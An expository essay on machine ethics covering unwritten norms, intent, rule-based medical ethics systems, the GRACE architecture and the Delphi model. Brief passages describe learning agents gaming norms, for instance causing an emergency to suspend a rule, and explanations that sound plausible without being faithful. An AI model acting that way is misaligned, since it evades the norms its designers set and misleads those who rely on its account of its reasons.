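# Machine ethics beyond written rules: inferring unwritten norms and intent, and explaining purposes

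## Unwritten rules, intent and purpose explained

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) distinguishes it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. Many people new to the subject think first of rules, usually the three laws from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. A dinner party in the 1950s illustrates what a list of rules leaves out.

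The American playwright Jean Kerr was expecting guests, so she told her young sons to stay out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. In the story, they broke none of these rules but ate the daisies on the dining table, which she had never told them not to do. Seo and Thorson (2022), in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, use the episode to argue that knowing the literal text of a rule is seldom enough without its "spirit or intent", and that every rule needs further rules for applying it. Kerr had already tried adding missing rules to her list. In the passage from her 1957 book that Fred (2020) reprints on his blog in *Fred's Book Club*, one of the same boys has made flour paste and glued together the pages of the Sunday magazine section. She now forbids this, but the new rule did not cover eating the daisies.

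Four abilities would have helped the boys, and an ethical machine needs all of them. The first is inferring norms. The boys could have worked out that in this house, as in most, nobody eats the centrepiece. A norm like this is a standard that a group treats as binding and backs with some reaction when somebody breaches it. Seo and Thorson mention severe reactions, such as prison or the loss of a medical licence, but a mother's displeasure at finding a vase of bare stems is a sanction too. Nobody needs to have stated the norm, because it can be inferred from how people behave at tables and what happens to those who behave otherwise.

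To correctly apply the rules Kerr did state, a child also has to consider each rule's purpose, or what it exists to achieve or prevent. A boy who leaves his scooter on the front steps has kept to the text of the bicycle rule, meaning what its words literally cover, but a guest may still break an ankle. If he runs into the living room because a candle has tipped over, he has broken the text of another rule but done what his mother would want.

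Kerr also wanted the house to be fit for guests that evening, and her list was an attempt to spell out that larger goal. Reading a request by its intent means doing what the person wants, including what they leave unsaid. This overlaps with finding the norm, but the two can differ. The norm about centrepieces applies no matter who gives the instructions, while Kerr's wish to keep the living room clear might lapse by the next morning.

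When asked why they ate the daisies, the boys could say that they were hungry or that nobody had told them not to. Hunger may well have been the reason. The lack of a rule is quite a good defence, but it has little to do with why they ate the daisies. A machine in their position should be able to say truthfully what its action was for.

### Three things that "purpose" can mean

A rule's purpose is what its maker meant it to achieve. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning system when its computers reported missiles coming from the United States. His orders required him to report any apparent launch up the chain of command at once. As Seo and Thorson retell it, he doubted that the alert could have cleared 28 or 29 levels of checks so quickly, and the radar operators had reported no launch, so he reported a malfunction instead. The order presumably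 existed so that Soviet leaders could answer a real attack, and passing on a false alarm would have served that aim very badly. Petrov was not sure he had been right until about 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. Acting on the order's purpose worked here, but it depended on one man's guess about the facts, and the same freedom would be dangerous in the hands of someone who guessed worse.

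Intent is what the person giving an instruction means by it. Suppose a student tells an AI assistant with access to her computer to free up some disk space. Deleting her thesis would do that, but she only wants room for new files and would never have thought to say that the thesis must stay. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats such underspecified instructions as a normal part of the work, and the company expects its models to fill in the details on their own while keeping side effects under control.

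The machine's own purpose is the outcome it chose its action to bring about. A chess program moves a bishop because its search found a continuation in which the opponent loses her queen and then the game. The father who set up the program may have wanted his daughter to enjoy a close match, and the firm that wrote it wanted sales, but the program selected the move to win. Whether a machine can have a purpose in a stricter sense depends on how one defines intention. It is easy to confuse these different purposes when answering the question "why did you do that?". "I deleted the files to help you free up space" may accurately describe what the student asked for without establishing what the assistant was pursuing.

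### Kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor divided ethical agents into four kinds in 2006, and his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) explains the division for general readers. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, since they reduce the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine designed to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in varied situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because they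 are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist.

A robot with no arms would have left Kerr's daisies alone, so it would count as implicitly ethical in that one respect. This kind of safety is limited by the designer's foresight. Allen and colleagues describe a machine built out of constraints as having a "bounded morality", meaning that it behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers predicted. The abilities that the Kerr boys lacked are mostly for handling situations nobody predicted, so they belong to explicit agents.

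It is hard to tell which machines are explicit agents. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) object that Moor's scheme depends on examining a machine's internal reasoning, which is hopeless for systems as complex and opaque as current ones. They propose an external test instead. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. An agent is explicitly ethical if the theory that best predicts its behaviour also identifies certain options as ethical, but nobody can guarantee that it will always take one of them. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler at the top of some stairs. If the maker can prove that the cleaner will never push the child, it is an implicit agent, and any push is a product defect. If the cleaner generally avoids pushing children because of how it weighs consequences,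 but nobody can prove that it always will, it is an explicit agent, and people can fairly demand a good excuse when it does push one.

Oddly, better predictions could turn an explicit agent into an implicit one without any change to the machine. Still, the definition shows that letting a machine use judgement means giving up some guarantees about its behaviour. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be of much use unless the agent applying them can reason about them. They want a self-driving car to break a traffic rule when doing so greatly reduces the risk of a serious accident. Such a car can't be guaranteed never to break a traffic rule.

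The usual division of ways a machine might acquire such judgement, into top-down and bottom-up design, comes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote the book *Moral Machines* (2009). They had already used it with Iva Smit in *Artificial morality* (2005). Wallach defines the two terms in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009). Top-down design uses rules, standards or theories, such as the Ten Commandments or the utilitarian maxim, to guide how the system is built. In bottom-up design, nobody defines the rules explicitly. The system tries out courses of action and learns from rewards for praiseworthy ones.

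Wallach thought both approaches had serious limits. A machine that calculated the greatest good for the greatest number would need vast knowledge of the world and human psychology, and an enormous amount of computation. Learning algorithms fell far short of what very young children do. He also argued that reasoning would need support from other faculties, including a theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and intentions. Inferring the intent behind a request depends heavily on theory of mind.

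Wallach's verdict on learning algorithms was fair in 2009 but is now badly out of date. The division of methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid has lasted, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) still uses it. Its bottom-up example is Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million human annotations. Delphi differs from the learner Wallach had in mind, which finds out what is right by acting and being rewarded, because it learns to reproduce the verdicts people have given. "Imitation-trained" is therefore a more exact name for systems like Delphi, and "rule-based" is more exact for systems that derive their verdicts from explicitly represented principles.

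### What a language model is

Most imitation-trained systems today are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Seo and Thorson discuss, has 175 billion parameters.

Training begins with an enormous collection of text. The training program gives the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this an immense number of times. To produce text, the system picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and runs again. Nobody enters a moral rule during this training, but people write a great deal about what others did and how everyone reacted, and a network has to pick up the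 patterns in those reactions to predict such writing well. For example, text about a hostess whose children have eaten the centrepiece seldom goes on to describe her as pleased.

A network trained only in this way continues text, which is different from answering questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers. People or other models then compare its answers, and the developers adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. Many recent models also learn from problems whose answers a program can check, and write out a stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they reply.

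Some developers add a written statement of their aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and it plays a crucial role in their training. Developers set the principles top-down but the network learns them bottom-up, so the old division between the two approaches fits such a system poorly. When Anthropic presented the new version in January 2026, it gave a reason that Kerr would have recognised: a model can apply specific rules badly in situations nobody anticipated, so it needs to understand why its makers want it to behave in certain ways. OpenAI similarly instructs its models to prioritise the "letter and spirit" of instructions from a higher authority when instructions conflict.

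In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that following the spirit of rules is necessary and that language models are good at it, but he doesn't expect this approach to hold up once systems become capable enough, and he cites Asimov's robots as a warning. In Moor's domestic example, a robot assistant that took seriously its duty to prevent all harm to humans might interfere with many of its owner's plans, since most plans carry some risk. The text of a rule at least sets clearer limits, so the few fixed prohibitions that Anthropic keeps for especially high-stakes behaviour, which it calls hard constraints, seem a sensible hedge.

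Seo and Thorson raise a different objection. They argue that learning to follow a rule takes continuing contact with a community that corrects one's mistakes, whereas GPT-3 learned from a fixed body of text. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2022, because human ratings are a form of correction and today's assistants can revise or defend their answers when criticized in a conversation. Still, a model's parameters usually stay fixed between rounds of training, so it will reflect a norm that changed last month only if somebody includes the change in the text it is given.

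### Explaining an action and explaining its purpose

Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California and did not try to use a particular credit card until he had nearly reached the Pacific, where a petrol pump rejected it. Allen and colleagues report that the card company's computer had flagged the account because the card was in use almost 2,000 miles from home, with no trail of purchases leading there. This explains the refusal by what led to it. The refusal can also be explained by its purpose, which was to stop a thief from spending Allen's money. Someone who knows the trigger can avoid it next time by making purchases along the way. Knowing the purpose helps a cardholder see that proving his identity should settle the matter, and Allen did get the flag removed by telephoning the company.

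The purpose in this case was the company's. The computer matched a pattern and quite possibly represented no outcome. Everyday speech hides this difference because people readily describe machines as if they had goals. Moor, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls this taking the intentional stance, and his example is a word processor that corrects a misspelling because "its goal is to correct our spelling errors". He allows that people can talk this way without believing it. The habit helps people predict what software will do, but it also makes it easy to state a purpose that sounds true and may correspond to nothing that happened inside the machine.

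An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the company tells Allen that his location triggered the refusal, when the program had actually reacted to the hour of the night. He would believe the explanation because it makes sense. He would buy his coffee in Arizona and find the card refused again at the next midnight stop. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the action, so it helps with the next case.

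Early proposals for testing ethical machines did not check whether a machine acted for the reasons it gave. Moor suggested judging a robot mainly by whether it could give "persuasive justifications" as good as those of a good human decision-maker. A plausible justification is some evidence that the robot can recognise a good reason, but that reason may have played no part in what it did, as with the rule about daisies that nobody had made. The problem is worse with language models, because their training rewards answers that raters like, and raters cannot see what produced an explanation. Allen and colleagues describe another proposal, a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a human and a machine did, and the machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. This test considers only conduct. A machine that behaved well and explained itself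 persuasively could therefore pass both tests even if it acted for some other reason.

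## Systems that follow written moral rules

People can read the principles behind a rule-based system's verdicts, which reduces the risk that its stated reasons are not its real ones. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built an early system of this kind for medical ethics in the mid-2000s. They thought a machine that judged correctly but could cite no principle for its judgements would lack something essential. They had a program infer the principle from experts' verdicts instead of writing it themselves.

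### Learning a principle from cases

The Andersons chose a dilemma that health workers often face, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a nurse has recommended. The nurse can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence (not harming the patient), beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare) and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross relied on the judgement of thoughtful people to resolve conflicts between duties, but a computer needs a procedure for resolving them.

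To get one, the Andersons scored each option on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Only 18 different cases could arise within this narrow dilemma. They took the right answers from a book by the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree.

The program used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules, to learn when one option "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. The Andersons gave it four cases with the better option first, as positive examples, and the same four with the order reversed, as negative examples. It started with the hypothesis that every option supersedes every other, which wrongly covered the negative examples as well. It then added and tightened conditions until the hypothesis covered all the positive examples and none of the negative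 ones. Each condition sets a minimum for the difference between the two options' scores on some duty.

The resulting principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or beneficence severely. A decision is fully autonomous when the patient understands her condition and the likely results of refusing, and nothing such as pressure from other people, pain, medication or irrational fear distorts her choice. The principle gave the expected answer in all 14 cases that the program had not been trained on.

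Hooker and Kim, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, describe a related case with numbers in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. The system reminds a patient to take medicine that will make her slightly more comfortable if she takes it on time, and she refuses. The system can then notify the person overseeing her care, which corresponds to trying again in the original dilemma, or do nothing more.

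| Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Difference | 0 | +2 | −4 |

Neither option harms her, and losing a little comfort scores −1, which is not a severe violation. Neither ground for a challenge applies, so the machine should not notify anyone and doesn't have to determine whether her decision was fully autonomous.

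Adding up each row would have given the same answer here, −1 for notifying and +1 for not notifying. In other cases, the sums and the learned principle can give different answers. Suppose a patient who fully understands her illness refuses a treatment that would spare her serious harm. Accepting her refusal might score −2, −2 and +2, and trying again to persuade her +2, +2 and −2. The totals favour trying again, but the learned principle favours accepting her refusal because it is fully autonomous.

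The Andersons put the principle into two prototypes. A health worker answers MedEthEx's questions about a case, and the program converts the answers into scores and gives advice with a justification. EthEl acts by itself, reminding elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm or lost benefit could result from a missed dose and how many hours it would take to occur. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient, and later for notifying the doctor, until the principle favours that action. The Andersons claimed that EthEl only just met Moor's definition of an explicit ethical agent, within its one domain.

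Getting all 14 answers right is a good result, but the test was very small. All the cases came from one dilemma with two options, and all the answers came from one book. People had also made many of the moral judgments before the learning began, such as scoring a small loss of comfort as −1.

### Testing the reasons for an action

Hooker and Kim object to relying on experts' intuitions at all. Experimental philosophers have found that morally irrelevant details sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists do any better. They concede that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also point out that the Andersons' method has nothing to learn from when experts disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such decisions, but a machine looking after a patient can't always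 abstain, since doing nothing is also a choice.

They also object to putting a number on autonomy. Suppose a company testifies falsely against an innocent manager and sends her to prison, because this satisfies the media and raises the share price for 10,000 stockholders. If each stockholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh them. With a single stockholder, −2 would be enough. Her autonomy surely doesn't depend on how many people would profit from ignoring it. This is a good argument against adding up scores, but it is weaker against the principle that the Andersons' program learned, under which a fully autonomous decision stands however large the other numbers are. But the program could learn that kind of limit only from cases, and none of its cases involved anyone who stood to gain at the patient's expense.

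Their alternative starts from the idea that an action, unlike a hiccup, comes with reasons. Hooker and Kim write every action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". If certain reasons justify an action for one agent, they argue, the same reasons justify it for anybody to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to believe, without being irrational, that it could still act on its reasons if everyone who had them did the same. They call this the generalization principle and express it in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity:

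◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that a performs the action. The part beginning with ∀x adds that everyone to whom the reasons apply acts the same way. P stands for "it is physically possible that", and ◇ stands for "a can rationally believe that".

In their example, a shopper sees watches in an open case and steals one because he wants a new watch and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole a watch, the shop would put them under glass, and nobody could get away with it any longer. The plan fails the test because one of the reasons for it would no longer hold if everyone followed it.

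Some lies would still achieve their purpose if everyone in the same position told them. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) discusses the office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They lied to avoid revealing the family's location, and the lie would still do this if everyone in their position told it and the police stopped believing it.

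A designer could cheat the test by describing the reasons too narrowly. For example, a self-driving ambulance might be instructed to use its siren on routine trips between two particular addresses between 9 and 10 in the morning. This instruction would pass, because it would apply so rarely that other drivers would still make way for sirens even if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason for using the siren is to make the trip faster, and if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would learn to ignore sirens. Hooker and Kim therefore require the reasons in a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasons.

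They add a principle against interfering with other people's plans. A robot that pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross if no car was coming. Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent must choose one it can rationally believe will do the most good.

Under these principles, the machine should notify the supervisor about the patient who refuses her medicine, which is the opposite of the Andersons' verdict. Notifying the supervisor forces nothing on the patient and doesn't stop her from doing anything she had planned. She may prefer that the supervisor not know, but Hooker and Kim do not count a preference as a plan. They see no clear reason to think that notifying fails the generalization test, and they assume that it does slightly more good.

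A change in the facts can reverse this. In Hooker and Kim's 2019 version, the drug keeps the patient from becoming disoriented, and the nursing home confines disoriented patients to the building because the streets outside are busy. If she plans to go out anyway, and has a coherent reason for taking the risk, reporting her refusal interferes with her plan. The machine may then report it only if she freely agreed to such reports when she entered the home. Once she has agreed, the only plan she can rationally hold is to go out if she has taken her medicine. The machine reports her only if she has not taken it, so its rule and her plan never apply at the same time.

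A patient's wish for privacy seems to bear on her autonomy even if she has no plan that depends on it. Hooker and Kim would regard this as the kind of intuition they want to do without. But somebody had to decide that autonomy covers plans and not wishes, and that decision settled the medication case just as Buchanan and Brock's opinion had settled it for the Andersons. Hooker and Kim's approach is also further from a working machine, because people still have to identify the true reasons behind each instruction and work out what would happen if everybody acted on them. Hooker and Kim call building a machine that could do this an "extremely daunting challenge".

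### Reasons that can be defeated

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. Your promise is a reason to keep going, but the child's danger is a stronger reason to stop. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use this standard example to distinguish a reason, which contributes to a verdict, from the verdict itself. The promise remains a reason even when it is outweighed, which is why you may feel that you owe your friend an apology. Such a reason is defeasible, meaning that it counts for an action but a stronger consideration can defeat it. A system built on defeasible reasons stores the reasons and a ranking of them, then works out which are undefeated in each case, so it needs no single principle covering every case.

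*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent design of this type. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, divides an AI agent into three parts. A Moral Module uses explicit logic to work out which types of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which can contain almost any existing AI agent, including a language model, picks the most useful action of a permissible type. A Guard checks that action and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type. A Moral Advisor outside the machine, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects the machine's mistakes.

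One example is a hypothetical AI therapist whose Moral Module at first has two rules: it must protect sensitive information about a patient, and it must follow any wish a patient expresses. The second rule outranks the first. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location counts as sensitive, so the privacy rule applies. He has expressed no wish, so no other rule applies. The machine can't effectively call for help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing.

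The Moral Advisor objects in a fixed form, stating what the machine did, what it should have done, and why. Here, the machine stayed idle, but it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds a rule that foreseeable harm is a reason to report the danger, and ranks this rule above every rule that applied in the criticized case. Only the privacy rule had applied, so the new rule outranks only that one.

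Later a patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply:

```
FACT IN THE MESSAGE               WHAT IT IS A REASON FOR

He says where he is going   --->  Keep his location private

^

|  defeats

|
He expects to hurt himself  --->  Report the danger

|

|  conflict, no ranking

|
He asks not to be stopped   --->  Do as he asks
```

The danger to the patient overrides his privacy but not his request, because nobody has ranked the rule about danger against the rule about requests. The Moral Module therefore permits both reporting and not intervening. It leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module, which might base it on how likely the patient is to hurt himself or whether an intervention would succeed. If that module decides to make a call, the Guard checks the number and may block the call if it isn't to an emergency service.

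It is worrying that the moral reasoning stops here, because most people would think the danger matters more than the request, and the design leaves that judgement to the component whose reasoning is hardest to inspect. Another correction from the Moral Advisor would fix the ranking, but only after a patient had been at risk. Corrections may also apply too broadly, because the ranking is between general rules. After one correction about self-harm, any foreseeable harm covered by the new rule outranks any patient's privacy until somebody adds an exception.

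Whether this works in practice is still unknown. Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with the therapist example and report no test results. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for language models and one for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. They are developing a full version and plan to measure how much the moral constraints reduce performance, how reliably the agent follows them, and whether the system can use advice from real overseers.

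Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), deals with norms whose exceptions have exceptions of their own. For example, a medical emergency might defeat the rule against speeding, and thick fog might bring the rule back into force. Finding the reasons that suspend or restore a rule is laborious by hand, so Alcaraz developed an algorithm to extract them from data. He also warns of what he calls norm avoidance, where a learning agent games the norms instead of complying with them as its designer expected. If an emergency suspends a rule, for instance, an agent that would benefit from breaking the rule has an incentive to cause an emergency.

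### What a derivation can explain

A rule-based system can accurately explain how it reached a verdict. If a relative asks why the therapist revealed the patient's location, GRACE can answer from its rules that the patient was in foreseeable danger and that danger outranks privacy. The Moral Module used these same considerations, so anyone who disagrees knows which rule or ranking to dispute. By contrast, Knoks and Slavkovik complain that an agent trained only by reinforcement can justify its actions only by saying that it maximized its reward. When a conflict remains unresolved, though, even GRACE can explain only why the machine was free either to report the danger or to respect the patient's request, not why it chose one of them.

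The derivation doesn't explain why the danger counts as a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who donates money to Doctors Without Borders. The donation is right because people are dying, but explaining why their dying is a reason to donate requires a moral theory. A utilitarian would point to the bad consequences of letting them die, and a Kantian to a failure to respect their dignity. Both would agree that the donation is right because people are dying, so that answer doesn't show which theory, if either, lies behind it.

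Suppose the AI therapist's patient dies and a biographer asks for his records. If the privacy rule exists to spare patients harm, it may no longer apply, but if it expresses respect for patients, it probably still does. GRACE stores the rule and its rank but not its purpose, which is needed to decide whether the rule applies here.

The Andersons' system could truthfully justify its principle only by saying that it fits the verdicts of experts. Hooker and Kim offer a deeper justification, deriving their principles from the claim that reasons must be consistent. None of these systems can explain why its designers chose certain features of a case and ignored others. The standard list of principles in biomedical ethics includes a fourth, justice, which concerns the fair distribution of care and its burdens. The Andersons left it out because their dilemma didn't involve it. If a patient refused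 a scarce drug that somebody else urgently needed, their program would score the case on the usual three duties and leave out the other person's need. They allowed for adding duties when two cases with identical scores deserve different answers, but a person would first have to notice such a pair.

### Who decides whether a rule applies

A more radical objection is that no written rule determines how it should be applied. Seo and Thorson take this objection from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, a teacher shows a child the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks her to go on in the same way. She correctly writes 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, but when asked to start from 1000, she writes 1000, 1004, 1008. When the teacher protests, she replies that her rule was always to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. Her earlier answers are consistent with this rule and with infinitely many others.

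Seo and Thorson say the teacher could not settle the dispute by writing the rule as a computer program, because the program is itself written according to rules that somebody could misunderstand in the same way, and a real computer can malfunction. They conclude that it is "rules all the way down". The child's own conviction cannot settle it either, because then following a rule would be the same as believing that one is following it. On their account, 1002 is correct because of the practice of a community whose members learn from examples and correct one another. This makes ethics especially difficult, because people may not agree on which community should judge.

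The objection identifies a weakness in the medical systems. The learned principle depends on whether a loss of benefit is severe but contains no test of severity, so a doctor or an ethicist supplies the severity score. In GRACE, something has to decide whether a patient who writes "this job will be the death of me" has revealed a foreseeable harm. A further rule for interpreting such remarks would also contain words that need interpreting.

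However, the regress argument proves too much as a case against building rule-based machines, because it applies equally to nurses following a hospital's rules. Seo and Thorson do not conclude that such machines shouldn't be built, and they accept that an AI in continuing contact with a community could follow rules in the full sense. Their own account also suggests that the regress stops in practice. People catch a ball or continue a series of numbers without consulting a rule for each step, because they have been trained by practice and correction. A machine doesn't need endless rules either, but it does need a reliable way to be corrected.

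Defeasible rules with case-by-case correction spare designers from listing every exception in advance, because a new reason can defeat an old rule without anyone rewriting it. The Moral Advisor corrects the machine roughly as the teacher corrects the child, and its corrections carry more information than a bare "wrong" because they include a reason. If the machine were told only that staying idle was a mistake, it could adopt many rules that fit, from "report all harm" to "report anything that happens in a park". Once the advisor gives foreseeable harm as the reason, the machine can discard rules based on the park.

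This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The system still has to apply the word "foreseeable" to the next patient's message, and a correction helps only after someone has spotted a mistake. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the machine's reasons depends on the quality of the feedback. They leave open whether that feedback should come from users, expert committees or principles that emerge from public debate, and these sources might well disagree about the patient in the park. The system also has to recognize when a sentence expresses a danger or a wish. Jahn and colleagues expect that neural networks may help the Guard interpret what it observes, so even a system built to keep its moral reasoning explicit may rely on judgements that a network learned from examples.

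## Systems that learn moral judgement from examples

A network trained on enough human writing can usually classify "this job will be the death of me" as a complaint about work without being given a definition of danger. How much moral judgement it can acquire this way depends on its training data, which can include people's verdicts on situations, people's ratings of answers, written principles, or principles with the reasons behind them.

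### Collecting verdicts

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected people's moral judgements for training neural networks. It started with 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums (one for confessions, the other for people asking whether they had behaved badly), the advice column Dear Abby and a set of short everyday stories. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote between one and five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, producing 292,000 rules in total. Each rule joins an action to a judgement, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers were told to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old.

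One situation often produced conflicting rules. For "punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that injuring people is unacceptable, that people shouldn't steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. The dataset keeps all of these without ranking them.

Workers also labelled the rules on 12 dimensions, such as how good or bad the action is, whether it is legal, and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. They rated some actions as clearly good or bad but left them to the individual's discretion, and they rated others as morally neutral but said people feel strong pressure about them. Because a norm is a standard that a group backs with some reaction, the pressure label is probably better evidence of a norm than the moral label. But it records only a worker's opinion of the pressure, and nobody observed a reaction.

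Forbes and colleagues limited their study to English-speaking cultures in North America. They collected about 365,000 sets of labels for the 292,000 rules, so most rules were labelled by only one person. Fifty people labelled each rule in a subset of 400, which *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses to study disagreement. The public dataset doesn't include the annotators' age, gender or income, so these details had to be requested from its creators for that study.

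A rule of thumb leaves out what the person was trying to do. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) adds this in 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Each story has a norm, a situation, an intention and two actions that would both achieve the intention. One action respects the norm and the other breaks it, and each has a likely consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie so that she will be calm at home, and the norm is that people keep their pets on a leash. He can walk her on the leash for an hour, or he can let her run loose, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control. Both actions tire out the dog, so the intention alone isn't enough for a model to choose between them.

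Emelin and colleagues trained a language model to classify single actions as moral or immoral, and varied the information given with each action. They built three difficult test sets to check whether the model relied on shortcuts. The first contained norms unlike those in training. The second left out words that appear mainly in good actions or mainly in bad ones. In the third, the two actions in each story had the most similar wording.

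| Information given with the action | Unfamiliar norms | No telltale words | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Stating the norm raised scores by seven to nine points, which suggests that the model could relate an action to a rule. The scores in the last row are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence of moral judgement. The workers had mostly given good actions pleasant endings and bad actions unpleasant ones, so the model could get nearly everything right by detecting whether the story ended happily. It scored 98 to 99% even when given only the action and its consequence.

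Writing an acceptable action was harder for the models than recognizing one. Human raters gave the best single model 0.85 out of 1 for achieving the character's intention, but only 0.69 for respecting the norm. Emelin and colleagues then combined several models so that the system could anticipate consequences and check candidate actions before choosing one. The best combination raised the norm score to 0.92.

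### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI combined these datasets with others to train Delphi, which it released to the public in October 2021. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a judgement such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that about 1.5 million of its 1.7 million training examples came from Social Chemistry 101 and 144,000 from Moral Stories, with smaller numbers from a dataset about social bias and another of clear-cut ethical cases. They built Delphi on UNICORN, a language model already trained on common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For instance, judging that nobody should ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous.

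Training of this kind adjusts the network to reduce a quantity like this one:

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is a situation, jₙ is the judgement a person gave, and p is the probability that the network assigns to that judgement. The sum gets smaller as the network assigns more probability to the judgements people gave. The formula does not include their reasons for those judgements.

On examples not seen in training, Delphi agreed with the crowd workers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements, and that developers need to teach moral judgement explicitly. Their other results weaken this conclusion somewhat. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, which closed about two-thirds of its gap with Delphi, and Delphi reached 86.9% with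 only a thousandth of its training data. Much of the improvement may have come from learning what sort of answer these workers give. The comparison is also dated, since far stronger models have replaced both GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Delphi was more impressive when small changes in wording altered the situation. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this ability. When they added context to a simple action, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the shift.

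The public quickly found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later made users accept terms and conditions before asking anything. Delphi also did badly with acts that might be illegal. In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the team says that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, though people might well excuse it in an emergency. By the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) revised their preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the demo had received more than four million queries.

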